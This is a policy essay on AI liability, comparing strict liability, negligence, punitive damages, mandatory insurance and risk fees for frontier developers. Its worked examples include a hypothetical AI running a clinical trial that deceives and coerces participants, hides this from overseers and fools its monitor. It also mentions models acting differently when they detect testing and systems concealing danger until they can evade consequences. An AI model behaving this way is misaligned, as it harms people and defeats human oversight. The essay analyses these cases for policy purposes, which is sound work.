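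Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to using malfunctions as a test for strict liability. An ordinary device that meets its specifications has not malfunctioned, even if it hurts someone. But developers often define an AI safety measure by the outcome they want, such as blocking harmful content, so every failure counts as a malfunction, which he calls a "perfection tax". OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in one set of tests. Under the malfunction test, each request it failed to refuse would count as a malfunction, even if no developer could have done better. Worse, a developer that never tried to block such requests might not be liable at all.

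Ramakrishnan's rule avoids most of this problem. His definitions depend on what the model did or what people expected of it, so a developer cannot escape liability by setting no safety goals. The developer could also defend the 91.5 percent as reasonable care. The objection applies more strongly to the Rhode Island bill because the bill does not allow that defence. However, the bill applies only when the model itself does something that would be a tort if a human did it.

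### Harm after a reasonable release

Weil's view gives liability a larger role than the other view does when no one knows about a hazard. The difference may be small in practice for obvious malfunctions, such as a model stealing money, because juries may well find against the developer under either rule. It is larger when the developer persuades the jury that the release was reasonable, which is easier the less anyone could have known about the hazard.

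The difference can also affect how carefully a developer acts. In the example above, the smaller first release still left $5 million of expected harm. Suppose that halving the first group of customers again would cost another $2 million and reduce the expected harm by $2.5 million, and that any fault would still be found in time. Under strict liability the developer would do this, but under negligence it would do so only if it expected a court to require it. A court is unlikely to know that a twentieth of the customers is a better starting group than a tenth.

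Some harms involve no malfunction. A model might correctly answer a chemist's harmless question, and someone else might then use the answer to make a poison in a way that nobody had foreseen. Neither Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule nor the Rhode Island bill would easily cover this, since the model did what it was supposed to do. A general rule of strict liability could cover it, but would also give developers a reason to withhold useful answers.

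## Harms too large to pay for and too uncertain to insure

A developer cannot lose more than it owns, however strict the liability rule. Ramakrishnan thinks this counts against strict liability in particular, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets working on a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can reduce that chance by adopting a basic, an advanced or a comprehensive safety regime.

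| Safety regime | Price | Chance of the harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The last two columns add the cost of the regime to the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by $5 billion for the developer and by $200 billion for society. Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would cost society a fifth as much.

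A negligence rule can do better because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, adopting that regime costs the developer $50 million and removes the threat of damages. The basic regime would still cost $60 million, so the developer chooses the advanced one.

Ramakrishnan's figures do not support his claim that negligence liability also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. That regime costs $200 million even if it frees the developer from ever paying damages, while being negligent with the basic regime costs $60 million. A court that correctly required the comprehensive regime would therefore get the basic one, a worse result than if it had required less.

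On these figures, a developer would need more than $30 billion in assets for negligence liability to give it enough incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. For the advanced regime, the thresholds are $4 billion under negligence and $8 billion under strict liability. Negligence therefore has an advantage only for developers whose assets fall between the two thresholds for a given regime. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a frontier developer. This would keep liability with the developer but would not increase the assets it has to pay damages.

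Negligence has a clearer advantage when a precaution limits the size of a disaster. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion. Either disaster would ruin a developer worth less than $1 trillion, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might excuse the developer because it chose the safer release. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this argument with its executives, but have no similar argument under strict liability.

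A court would still have to decide what reasonable care was. Because the harm is so large, the court would not need to know the exact odds. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime costs $150 million, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the harm by more than 0.075 percentage points. But nobody can measure a difference that small for a disaster that has never happened.

An agency would have the same difficulty deciding what to require, but it could enforce its decision more easily. It could inspect the developer before release and fine it $300 million if it lacked the comprehensive regime. The developer can afford that fine and would expect to pay it if it didn't comply, so it would spend the $200 million on the regime.

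### Damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil's extra damages for smaller accidents are meant to deter catastrophes that no company could pay for. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes 100 people ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million.

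The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average losses of $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each of the 100 people receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation. Courts normally award punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Here the damages would make the developer pay for the risk it took, before a catastrophe leaves it unable to pay.

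Punitive damages match the risk a developer imposed only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Suppose that only one deployment in ten causes such an accident. A developer that imposes a risk worth $2 billion then expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of what it should. To make up the difference, the jury would have to award $20 billion when the smaller accident did happen.

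Weil's full proposal contains a formula that could make this correction. He sets it out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where each plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N · (CP/CT) · (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer's actions could have been expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if halving the chance of the injury also halves the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it cuts that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of the same measure across all compensable injuries.

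In the clinical trial, a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $1 million. Each plaintiff's $100,000 is a tenth of CT, so if EP and EA are equal, each receives a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million. The 100 plaintiffs together receive $20 billion, which is the correct amount.

But Weil then suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did, reasoning that the developer would withdraw it after such a failure. CT is then $10 million and the total falls back to $2 billion, so the developer again pays a tenth of what it should. The correction works only if the jury estimates how likely the warning was to occur, which is harder than adding up the injuries it caused.

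The choice also affects what developers do. Suppose a developer makes the warning half as likely without making the catastrophe any less likely. If the jury estimates CT correctly, the award doubles and expected punitive damages stay the same. If the jury uses the actual harm, expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer gains by making the warning less likely. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says he worries that companies might eliminate the accidents people can sue over and leave the catastrophic risk in place.

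Even a correct award may be impossible to collect. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay $20 billion. The correct award is $2 billion divided by the chance of a warning, so this developer can pay it only if that chance is at least 40 percent. If the chance is lower, the developer cannot pay in full, and the remedy fails for the same reason that ordinary damages do.

Weil says that the threat of punitive damages could work without anyone paying them, but only if each dangerous system is likely to produce a lesser accident before a catastrophe. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that very capable systems might cause no visible trouble until they could do serious harm and get away with it. Weil answered that such a system might still try too early and fail, or have a narrow goal for which being caught didn't matter. He conceded that other policies would be needed if warnings turned out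 to be unlikely.

American law is also a serious obstacle to awards this large. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Weil's $2 billion is 200 times the compensation in the clinical trial, and the corrected figure is 2,000 times. He does not expect courts to change these rules on their own. A state legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, and he thinks a statute that gave companies clear notice might also satisfy the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

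### A hundredfold range of awards

The clinical trial case assumes that the jury knew the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 percent. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.02 to 2 percent, the punitive damages could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion, even before any correction for rare warnings.

Weil expects each side to call its own experts, and he thinks large jury errors in individual cases are acceptable as long as juries are not biased overall. But errors by a factor of ten in either direction do not cancel out. If juries were equally likely to choose the lowest and the highest figure, the average award would be $10.1 billion, about five times the award at 0.2 percent. A developer with $5 billion would pay $2.6 billion on average, which is closer to the right amount only because the higher award would bankrupt it half the time.

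He replies that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict to be, and need it earlier, before a failure has revealed something about the system's dangers. This is a good answer when a precaution is expensive. An agency considering a $1 billion delay that would halve the risk would have to know whether halving it was worth $100 million or $10 billion. But if a safeguard that halved the risk cost only $50 million, the agency could require it without deciding which experts were right. It would still have to know that the safeguard worked, and Weil prefers to leave that question to the developer.

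This reply also overstates how much hindsight helps the jury. Under Weil's formula, N is the risk that a reasonable person would have seen when the developer trained or deployed the system, so the jury should not raise its estimate just because something went wrong. He does think the accident could help evaluators choose which routes to catastrophe to examine. They could then test whether the system was able to follow such a route and, if so, how likely it was to do so. An agency could have ordered many of the same tests before release, though without the accident it might not have known which routes to test.

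### Chen and Hua's model of extreme risk

In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) present a formal economic model of partly autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, whose AI can cause ordinary accidents but may also cause harm on such a scale that full liability is impractical. Like Weil, they consider making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents. They find that this can discourage companies from giving the AI too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if it reduces research and development.

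A well-designed liability rule can lead companies to choose the right amount of both autonomy and research when the research reduces AI's risks in general, but no liability rule gives a fully efficient result when the research is aimed at the extreme risk. In the version published in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can perform better.

This is close to Weil's worry about companies that eliminate only the warnings. Higher damages for ordinary accidents reward a company for having fewer of them, but it gains little from research that makes a catastrophe less likely without changing the number of ordinary accidents. Under Weil's formula, that research would reduce the award by reducing N, but only if a jury could tell that it had worked. The less anyone knows about the extreme risk, the less a developer can count on a lower award.

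The result assumes regulations that actually limit the extreme risk, and for frontier models nobody may yet know which ones would.

### Insurance without odds

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. He was still proposing this in February 2026, together with strict liability and punitive damages, according to an announcement of his talk (Harvard College, 2026). A regulator would estimate the worst harm that a model could do, and the developer could deploy it after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount at a price the developer could afford. This would give a cautious insurer a say when a developer did not take catastrophic risks seriously.

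In 2024 Weil understood that insurance policies tended to cover no more than about $10 billion, although his paper assumed that up to $1 trillion might be insurable. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they weigh the benefits of safety rules, so $10 billion corresponds to about 1,000 deaths.

Even $10 billion of cover would move the developer in Ramakrishnan's example from the basic regime to the advanced one. If the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $100 million with the basic regime, $50 million with the advanced one and $10 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would still lose its own $5 billion in a disaster, so its total expected costs would be $160 million, $125 million and $215 million respectively.

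The insurer does not need to know the exact odds for this to work. It could charge twice as much for every regime, or half as much, and the developer would still choose the advanced one. But the insurer must see which regime the developer uses and know roughly how much safer one regime is than another. If it charged every developer the same premium, this developer would go back to the basic regime.

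Geistfeld (2026) also warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can harm the people it is meant to protect if their insurance costs rise by more than the extra safety is worth. This is most likely when insurers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, because the premiums then pay for compensation but do little to prevent accidents.

Insurers normally set premiums using past claims, but a catastrophe that has never happened has produced none. An insurer could charge enough to cover the worst plausible case, or exclude the catastrophe from the policy. Carpenter and colleagues propose a third possibility, in which insurers estimate the odds and losses in disaster scenarios. The estimates would go to decision-makers, and the scenario writers would revise the scenarios and add to them in later rounds.

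Their model treats disasters as random events that cause losses of varying size. In the simplest version, the expected annual loss is the expected number of disasters per year times the average loss per disaster. Suppose underwriters expect one scenario to occur once in 200 years and cost $20 billion, and another once in 1,000 years and cost $200 billion. The expected losses are $100 million and $200 million a year. An insurer that relied only on past claims would have estimated both at zero.

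Carpenter and colleagues want scenario writing kept independent of underwriting, which should stop people who invent a frightening story from also deciding how likely it is. They want each scenario to describe in detail what would cause the disaster and what might prevent it. This could draw attention to neglected fears, and it could also calm exaggerated ones, because some stories look much less plausible once someone has to explain every step.

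The odds would still rest largely on judgment. If the second disaster were really ten times more likely than the underwriters thought, the two scenarios together would cost $2.1 billion a year instead of $300 million. The government avoided this difficulty in its exercise with the Atlanta car bomb by asking insurers only how much they would lose. For AI, the underwriters would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot remove such deep uncertainty.

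### When insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can inspect a company, pay for safety research, charge the company more for poor practices or refuse to cover it. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information.

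In his paper, Cristian Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. These people can't put pressure on the company by ceasing to buy its product, as customers can. Trout also thinks that companies are especially prone to misjudge rare disasters and that AI company founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer has a reason to correct them because it would have to pay for a disaster.

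Trout does not expect suitable insurance for frontier AI to emerge on its own. He proposes requiring the few major developers to insure the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund this research.

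A mutual makes sense when outsiders know little, because its members understand frontier models and have a reason to check on one another, since they share the losses. A single insurer also has no competitors to undercut. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman suggests a similar arrangement without an ordinary insurance policy, in which frontier companies would jointly owe whatever damages one of them could not pay, much as American insurers pay into state funds that cover the claims of a failed insurer.

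Neither arrangement creates new money, however. Five developers with $5 billion each have $25 billion between them, one-eighth of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example. With that much to lose, they would want each member to adopt the advanced regime but would have no financial reason to insist on the comprehensive one. They might also all overlook the same hazard, and an unexpected fault shared by their models could hurt several of them at once.

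The law could instead limit a developer's liability to what it can insure. The United States did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which van der Merwe and colleagues suggested as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that regulators can make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to regulate AI that well, so AI developers should bear the risk of the largest losses themselves. But a $15 billion limit would weaken deterrence only slightly if the developer had just $5 billion, and requiring it to insure up to that limit would make it more careful than unlimited liability alone. Weil's objection is stronger for a developer that could pay much more than the limit.

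### Paying the government for the risk

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the risk they create. The fee is due even if no harm follows, so the developer pays it while it still has money. In Ramakrishnan's example, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion under the basic regime, $1 billion under the advanced regime and $200 million under the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime and could easily afford the total cost of $400 million, a result that none of the private arrangements achieves.

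To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which favours answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. This encourages people to answer honestly and think hard. Trout argues that the method uses people's private knowledge better than the alternatives do.

An honest survey can still produce a poor estimate when nobody knows the risk. In the AXRP interview, Weil made a similar point about taxing AI risk in general. He said that if anyone could measure a system's risk before deployment, the government could simply decide whether to allow it. For the $1 trillion catastrophe in his example, estimates of 0.02 to 2 percent would produce fees from $200 million to $20 billion, the same range as the jury's awards. A developer with $5 billion could pay the lowest fee, but the highest would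 prevent it from releasing the model.

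## Liability as a way to learn about risk

Weil expects that companies will find out how large their risks are and how to reduce them if they have to pay damages for the harm they cause. If he is right, liability is useful even when developers start out knowing no more than regulators. It could produce knowledge in three ways: developers may do research before release to avoid paying damages later, lawsuits may reveal facts that companies have kept private, and insurers may build up claims records that show how often things go wrong.

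### Research before release

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that would cause $200 million of harm. The developer can remove the fault for $10 million without first checking whether it is there. It can also spend $5 million on a perfect test for the fault. Under strict liability, the developer's expected costs depend on how often victims sue.

| Choice | Society's expected cost | Developer's expected cost if victims always sue | Developer's expected cost if victims sue 20% of the time |
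|---|---|---|---|
| Release untested | $20 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Fix without testing | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test, then fix if necessary | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

If victims always sue and the developer can pay damages, the developer runs the test, which is also the best choice for society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, credit this result to two 1992 papers, one by Louis Kaplow and Shavell and the other by Shavell alone, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Both found that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care.

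If victims sue only 20 percent of the time, the developer releases the model untested. It expects to pay $4 million in damages, although the expected harm to society is $20 million. The developer would pay up to $9 million for the test if victims always sued, but only up to $3 million if they sued 20 percent of the time. Below 5 percent, the test is worth nothing to the developer because it would not spend $10 million to fix a fault even if it knew about one.

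A developer can decide whether to test its model without knowing the exact chance of a fault. If victims always sue, testing is the cheapest choice whenever that chance is between about 2.6 and 50 percent, so a developer that has no idea where in that range its model falls should still test. This is probably the best argument for liability under shared ignorance, because deciding whether to investigate requires much less knowledge than deciding how safe the model should be. But the range depends on how often victims sue. If the chance of a suit is 20 percent, the developer would test only if the chance of a fault were above about 17 percent.

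The test also has to be reliable, because if it missed more than about a fifth of faults, the developer would do better to apply the fix without testing. That standard is hard to meet when some models identify a situation as a possible test and may behave differently as a result. And a developer can test only for faults that someone has thought of.

### Negligence and the choice not to know

Under negligence, the incentive to do research depends on how courts treat a developer's ignorance. Suppose now that the fix costs $30 million and only halves the chance that the fault causes harm. Without a test, the best choice is not to apply the fix, at an expected cost to society of $20 million. If everyone knew whether the model had the fault, the developer could apply the fix only if the fault was there, and the expected cost would fall to $13 million. The information is therefore worth $7 million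 to society.

A court might judge the developer by the true danger, as in the hindsight rule that Galligan describes. A developer that leaves a faulty model unfixed then pays for the harm, while one that applies the fix owes nothing, even if the harm still happens. Knowing about the fault would cut the developer's expected costs from $20 million to $3 million. The information is therefore worth $17 million to the developer, which would buy a $12 million test that is worth only $7 million to society. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence creates an excessive incentive to acquire information because a party that meets the standard of care escapes liability for the harm that remains.

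If the court instead judged the developer only by what it knew, the developer would have a reason not to test. An untested model has a 10 percent chance of a fault, so spending $30 million to prevent an expected $10 million of harm would be unreasonable. A developer that doesn't test would therefore owe nothing, while one that tests and finds the fault would have to spend $30 million to fix it.

The court could correct this by also asking whether the developer should have tested. If the test costs $5 million, the answer is yes, and the developer would run it to avoid damages. But the court must know roughly what the test would have achieved to reach that answer. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Shavell considered several versions of negligence and concluded that their effect on research depends on such details.

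Insurance complicates the result for strict liability too. Suppose a complete fix costs $100 million. A developer that does not test can insure against the $200 million harm for a premium of about $20 million. If it tests, it has a 90 percent chance of paying $5 million for the test alone and a 10 percent chance of paying $105 million for the test and the fix. Testing is cheaper on average, at $15 million, but a company that could barely afford $105 million might prefer the certain premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of learning that one faces higher costs "classification risk" and find that, when insurance is available, liability may give injurers too little reason to learn about their risks.

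This is more likely to affect a small company adapting someone else's model than one of the largest developers, which can absorb a $100 million repair. A developer could also remove the gamble by paying an insurer about $10 million before the test to cover any repair. It would then pay $15 million in total, whatever the result.

### What lawsuits bring to light

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath, which can expose what a developer knew. The accident also provides information. Weil argues that a jury is better informed than a regulator because it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

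In his example of the clinical trial, the AI system running the trial also fools a weaker but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. An agency approving the trial in advance might have counted the monitor as a safeguard, but a jury would know that it had failed. Other companies that rely on similar monitors could use that information at once.

A trial reveals information about a hazard too late to protect the people already harmed. Kaplow and Shavell pointed out in 1996 that information about harm can change what an injurer does only if the injurer has it before making the decision. A jury's findings can therefore prevent harm only from later releases, and courts are slow compared with AI developers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had already released GPT-5 when Adam Raine's family sued over GPT-4o in August 2025.

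So far, the suits against AI companies that Ramakrishnan describes have mostly produced accusations. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google model by one day. According to the complaint, this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Several other complaints make similar allegations. One also alleges that Microsoft, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short, approved the release through a safety board the two companies shared.

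OpenAI answered that the model had passed its safety tests, including those on users' mental health, as its published scorecard showed. Both sides' accounts come from their initial filings, which required no proof. If the plaintiffs proved their account, outsiders would learn how much to trust a developer's scorecard. They would learn less about hazards that nobody understands, because this danger was already familiar.

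Better evidence comes from the car industry. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study in which Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private lawyers investigating crashes had directly helped to start vehicle recalls. Reynolds thought the legal test for a defective design contributed to this. To show that a safer design was worth its cost, plaintiffs had to examine the existing one closely, usually by hiring an engineer.

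The study suggests that lawsuits reveal more when the plaintiff has to prove fault. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira make a similar general argument for negligence. Under strict liability, a plaintiff has less reason to investigate how the company tested its product or what its managers discussed, because winning does not depend on it. Losing this information would also weaken deterrence, since several studies have found that companies fear the harm a lawsuit does to their reputations more than the damages they might have to pay.

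Strict liability gives a developer the better incentive to do research before release, but negligence gives victims the better incentive to find out what the developer did. This makes the choice between them hard for anyone who wants liability mainly as a way to learn about risk. Ramakrishnan thinks victims' incentives differ little in practice. Even a plaintiff who does not have to prove carelessness has a reason to look for it, because juries award more for pain and suffering, and may add punitive damages, when a company has behaved badly. He also objects to making an injured person with a strong case spend more on it so that the public can learn.

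How easily the car findings carry over to AI depends on who holds the evidence. An engineer can buy the same car and take it apart, but an expert in a case about a hosted model needs the developer to provide the logs, the test results and access to the version that caused the harm. An open-weight model is more like the car, because anyone can download it and look for the fault.

### What cyber insurers failed to learn

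A single lawsuit can reveal one company's mistake, but estimating how often something goes wrong takes many cases. An insurer that covered 200 hospitals could notice that a triage model was making the same rare error in all of them. Insurers also have a financial reason to look, because they lose money when they set premiums too low. But a company has little reason to insure against harm it never has to pay for. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, says that insurance encourages companies to measure and predict risk more accurately but probably will not work without liability.

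Insurance against hacking and data theft is a discouraging precedent. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers have tried and failed for more than two decades to collect good data on these risks. Most companies did not have to report attacks unless the attackers took personal data, and many kept quiet about the rest, partly because they feared lawsuits. Early policies covered little except breaches of personal data, because those were the only incidents for which insurers had figures.

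Insurers later built up their own claims records, but attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and some doubled or tripled their customers' premiums. Although the records described earlier attacks accurately, they were a poor guide to later ones. Frontier models may well present the same problem, since each new model can fail in ways that earlier ones did not.

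Insurers also learned little about which precautions worked. They assessed customers with long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and pressure from brokers and clients kept many insurers from using more intrusive methods. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Even claims files did not always show which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want anyone to record or share this information, in case it came up in court.

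Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same difficulties with many AI risks, but not all. Crashes of self-driving cars are public and fairly frequent, so insurers can count them. But if a criminal uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software and write the code to exploit it, the company and its insurer may never discover that AI was involved, in which case they would record the attack as an ordinary hack.

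Insurers can also avoid learning about AI by refusing to cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A customer has no reason to file a claim for a loss that its policy excludes, so the insurer's records will not contain the loss.

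Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more hopeful. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they point out that several existing kinds of policy already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they predict that dedicated AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States, which shows that insurers can sell cover for a risk they do not understand well. That is good for victims, but it does not show that insurers learned how to reduce the risk by selling the cover. The history that Schwarcz and Wolff describe is better evidence on that question than the size of the market.

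### Reasons not to look

The lawyers who kept findings out of the cyber insurers' files were responding to liability. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits will likewise discourage AI developers from investigating their models and disclosing what they find. Companies already have commercial reasons not to look for dangers in their products, because bad news can hurt their reputations, and liability adds a legal reason. A developer can point to its tests as proof of reasonable care, but the test records may also help a victim prove what caused the harm. If the records show that the developer knew of the danger, it may also face punitive damages.

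The earlier example can include this effect. Suppose the $5 million test catches only 80 percent of faults, and the fix again costs $10 million and works completely. If victims have a 40 percent chance of winning damages, an untested release costs the developer $8 million on average. Testing first costs it $7.4 million on average, made up of $5 million for the test, $800,000 for fixes and $1.6 million in damages for faults the test misses. So the developer tests. But if the test records double the victims' chance of winning, expected damages rise to $3.2 million and the total to $9 million. Releasing the model untested is then cheaper for the developer, although it raises the cost to society from $9.8 million to $20 million.

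Defenders of strict liability can reply that it removes much of the problem, since the developer pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help only partly, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase the damages in practice. Strict liability also makes evidence about causation more dangerous to the company, because victims who show that its model caused the harm don't need to show that the company was careless.

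He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If it hosts the model, victims can use its logs to prove that a criminal used the model in an attack. If it publishes the weights, they may never be able to prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is more dangerous. Under negligence, it at least has to consider that a jury might find this choice careless, but strict liability has no such deterrent.

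Liability probably discourages developers from gathering some kinds of knowledge more than others. A test that finds a fixable fault before release can save the developer from paying damages, and this benefit may outweigh the risk of leaving a record that could be used in court. An investigation after an accident cannot undo the harm, and victims may use its findings against the developer. Logs that connect users' harm to a particular model have the same disadvantage. Liability is therefore most likely to suppress the information that other companies need to learn from an accident.

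Even people who want a larger role for insurance accept that liability can lead companies to hide what they learn about risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for building an AI insurance industry, says that companies and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It says there is no reason to expect AI to be different. Legal scholars have made similar arguments about toxic chemicals since the 1990s.

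None of these works measures how much research companies have avoided because of liability, and doing so would be difficult because a test that a company decided not to run leaves little trace. AI companies also sometimes disclose information despite the risk of liability. Anthropic showed METR internal evidence about the speed of its research and published dangerous findings about Mythos Preview, although both could help a plaintiff. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies do not act purely from narrow self-interest, but thinks it would be unwise to assume that they are much more public-spirited than other makers of dangerous products.

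Lawsuits revealed defects in the car industry but kept findings hidden in cyber insurance, partly because crashes are visible and an American agency can investigate them and require recalls, while a hacked company often controls both the evidence and the decision to tell anyone. Ramakrishnan notes that agencies overseeing cars, chemicals and consumer products give manufacturers reasons to test and disclose, and that AI developers mostly lack these reasons. The favourable evidence about lawsuits from the car industry therefore partly reflects their combination with regulation.

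### Making ignorance more expensive

Courts could try to reverse the incentive by awarding extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate its model or to hire independent evaluators to do it. In the first example, the developer released its model untested because victims had only a 20 percent chance of suing. Testing would be cheaper if a developer that skipped it had to pay more than $100 million in extra damages on top of the $200 million for the harm. If the chance of a suit were 10 percent, the extra damages would have to exceed $400 million.

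The remedy's advantage over Weil's punitive damages is that the jury only has to decide whether the developer looked for hazards, not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But the amount still depends on how many victims never sue, which is hard to know, and the developer has to be able to pay it.

A developer could also look for hazards without trying hard to find them. It might run many tests for familiar problems and few for the ones it fears, or choose evaluators who are unlikely to find anything serious. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, warns that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. Extra damages for failing to hire an evaluator could make this worse by increasing demand for lenient ones. A court would then have to judge the quality of the investigation, which requires some idea of what a good one would have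 found.

Weil prefers to require liability insurance because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. The insurer therefore has a better incentive to judge accurately than an auditor who is paid a fee. Yet cyber insurers also risked their own money, and many still relied on questionnaires for fear of losing customers. Trout's proposal for a single mutual insurer would remove that fear, though its members could still agree to be lenient with one another.

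A legislature could also make the evidence less dangerous to the company that creates it by abolishing punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering, so that knowing about a danger would no longer increase what the company owes. Ramakrishnan thinks this tradeoff is not worth making, because paying only for the actual harm often gives companies too little reason to be careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that governments let companies report incidents anonymously to a shared database, which would allow some of the learning to happen separately from deciding who pays.

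Ramakrishnan doubts that courts or legislatures can solve the problem by changing liability rules. He wants a government body, or outside experts whose neutrality people can trust, to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly. The model of testing supports his proposal where victims rarely sue or damages exceed what a developer owns, because an order to run the $5 million test works even in those cases. It gives less support where suits are likely and the developer can pay, because strict liability already makes the test worthwhile unless the developer's fear of the test records outweighs the benefit.

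### Harms that never reach a court

People can learn from lawsuits and claims records only about harms that have happened and that someone has traced to a model. A model's failed attempt to break into a bank may reveal as much about its dangers as a successful one, but nobody has a loss to sue over.

Rare faults can take a long time to appear in court records. Suppose the industry releases ten major models a year, one in 50 has a certain kind of fault, and each faulty model causes one serious accident. Such an accident would happen about once every five years. If victims trace only one accident in five to the model responsible, courts would see a case about once every 25 years. By the second case, the models on sale would probably have little in common with the one in the first.

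Weil acknowledges that tort law can't reach some harms even when people can reconstruct what happened. In his example, Meta publishes a model's weights, and Chinese laboratories learn from them and move closer to the frontier. This puts pressure on OpenAI to hurry, and it releases a system that hurts someone. Meta's decision contributes to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable. A lawsuit against OpenAI might establish what was wrong with its system without examining the effect of Meta's release.

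A developer can investigate a danger before release even if it has never hurt anyone. But it has a financial reason to do so only if it expects victims to trace the harm to it and sue. Where they cannot, liability also leaves no record of the harm.

### Safety research that rivals can use

Even a developer that pays for every harm it causes may do too little research, because some of the benefit goes to its rivals. Suppose a $50 million project would discover how to detect a certain kind of deception in AI models, and each of five developers could use the method to reduce its expected damages by $20 million. The project would save the industry $100 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would save only $20 million, so none of them does it.

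Economists call such knowledge a public good because one company can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep them from using it. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that liability alone is not an effective tool for such problems. The difficulty is greatest for basic research into making models safe, which every developer could use. Liability can much more reliably encourage tests of one model's peculiarities, because they are mainly useful to the company that built it.

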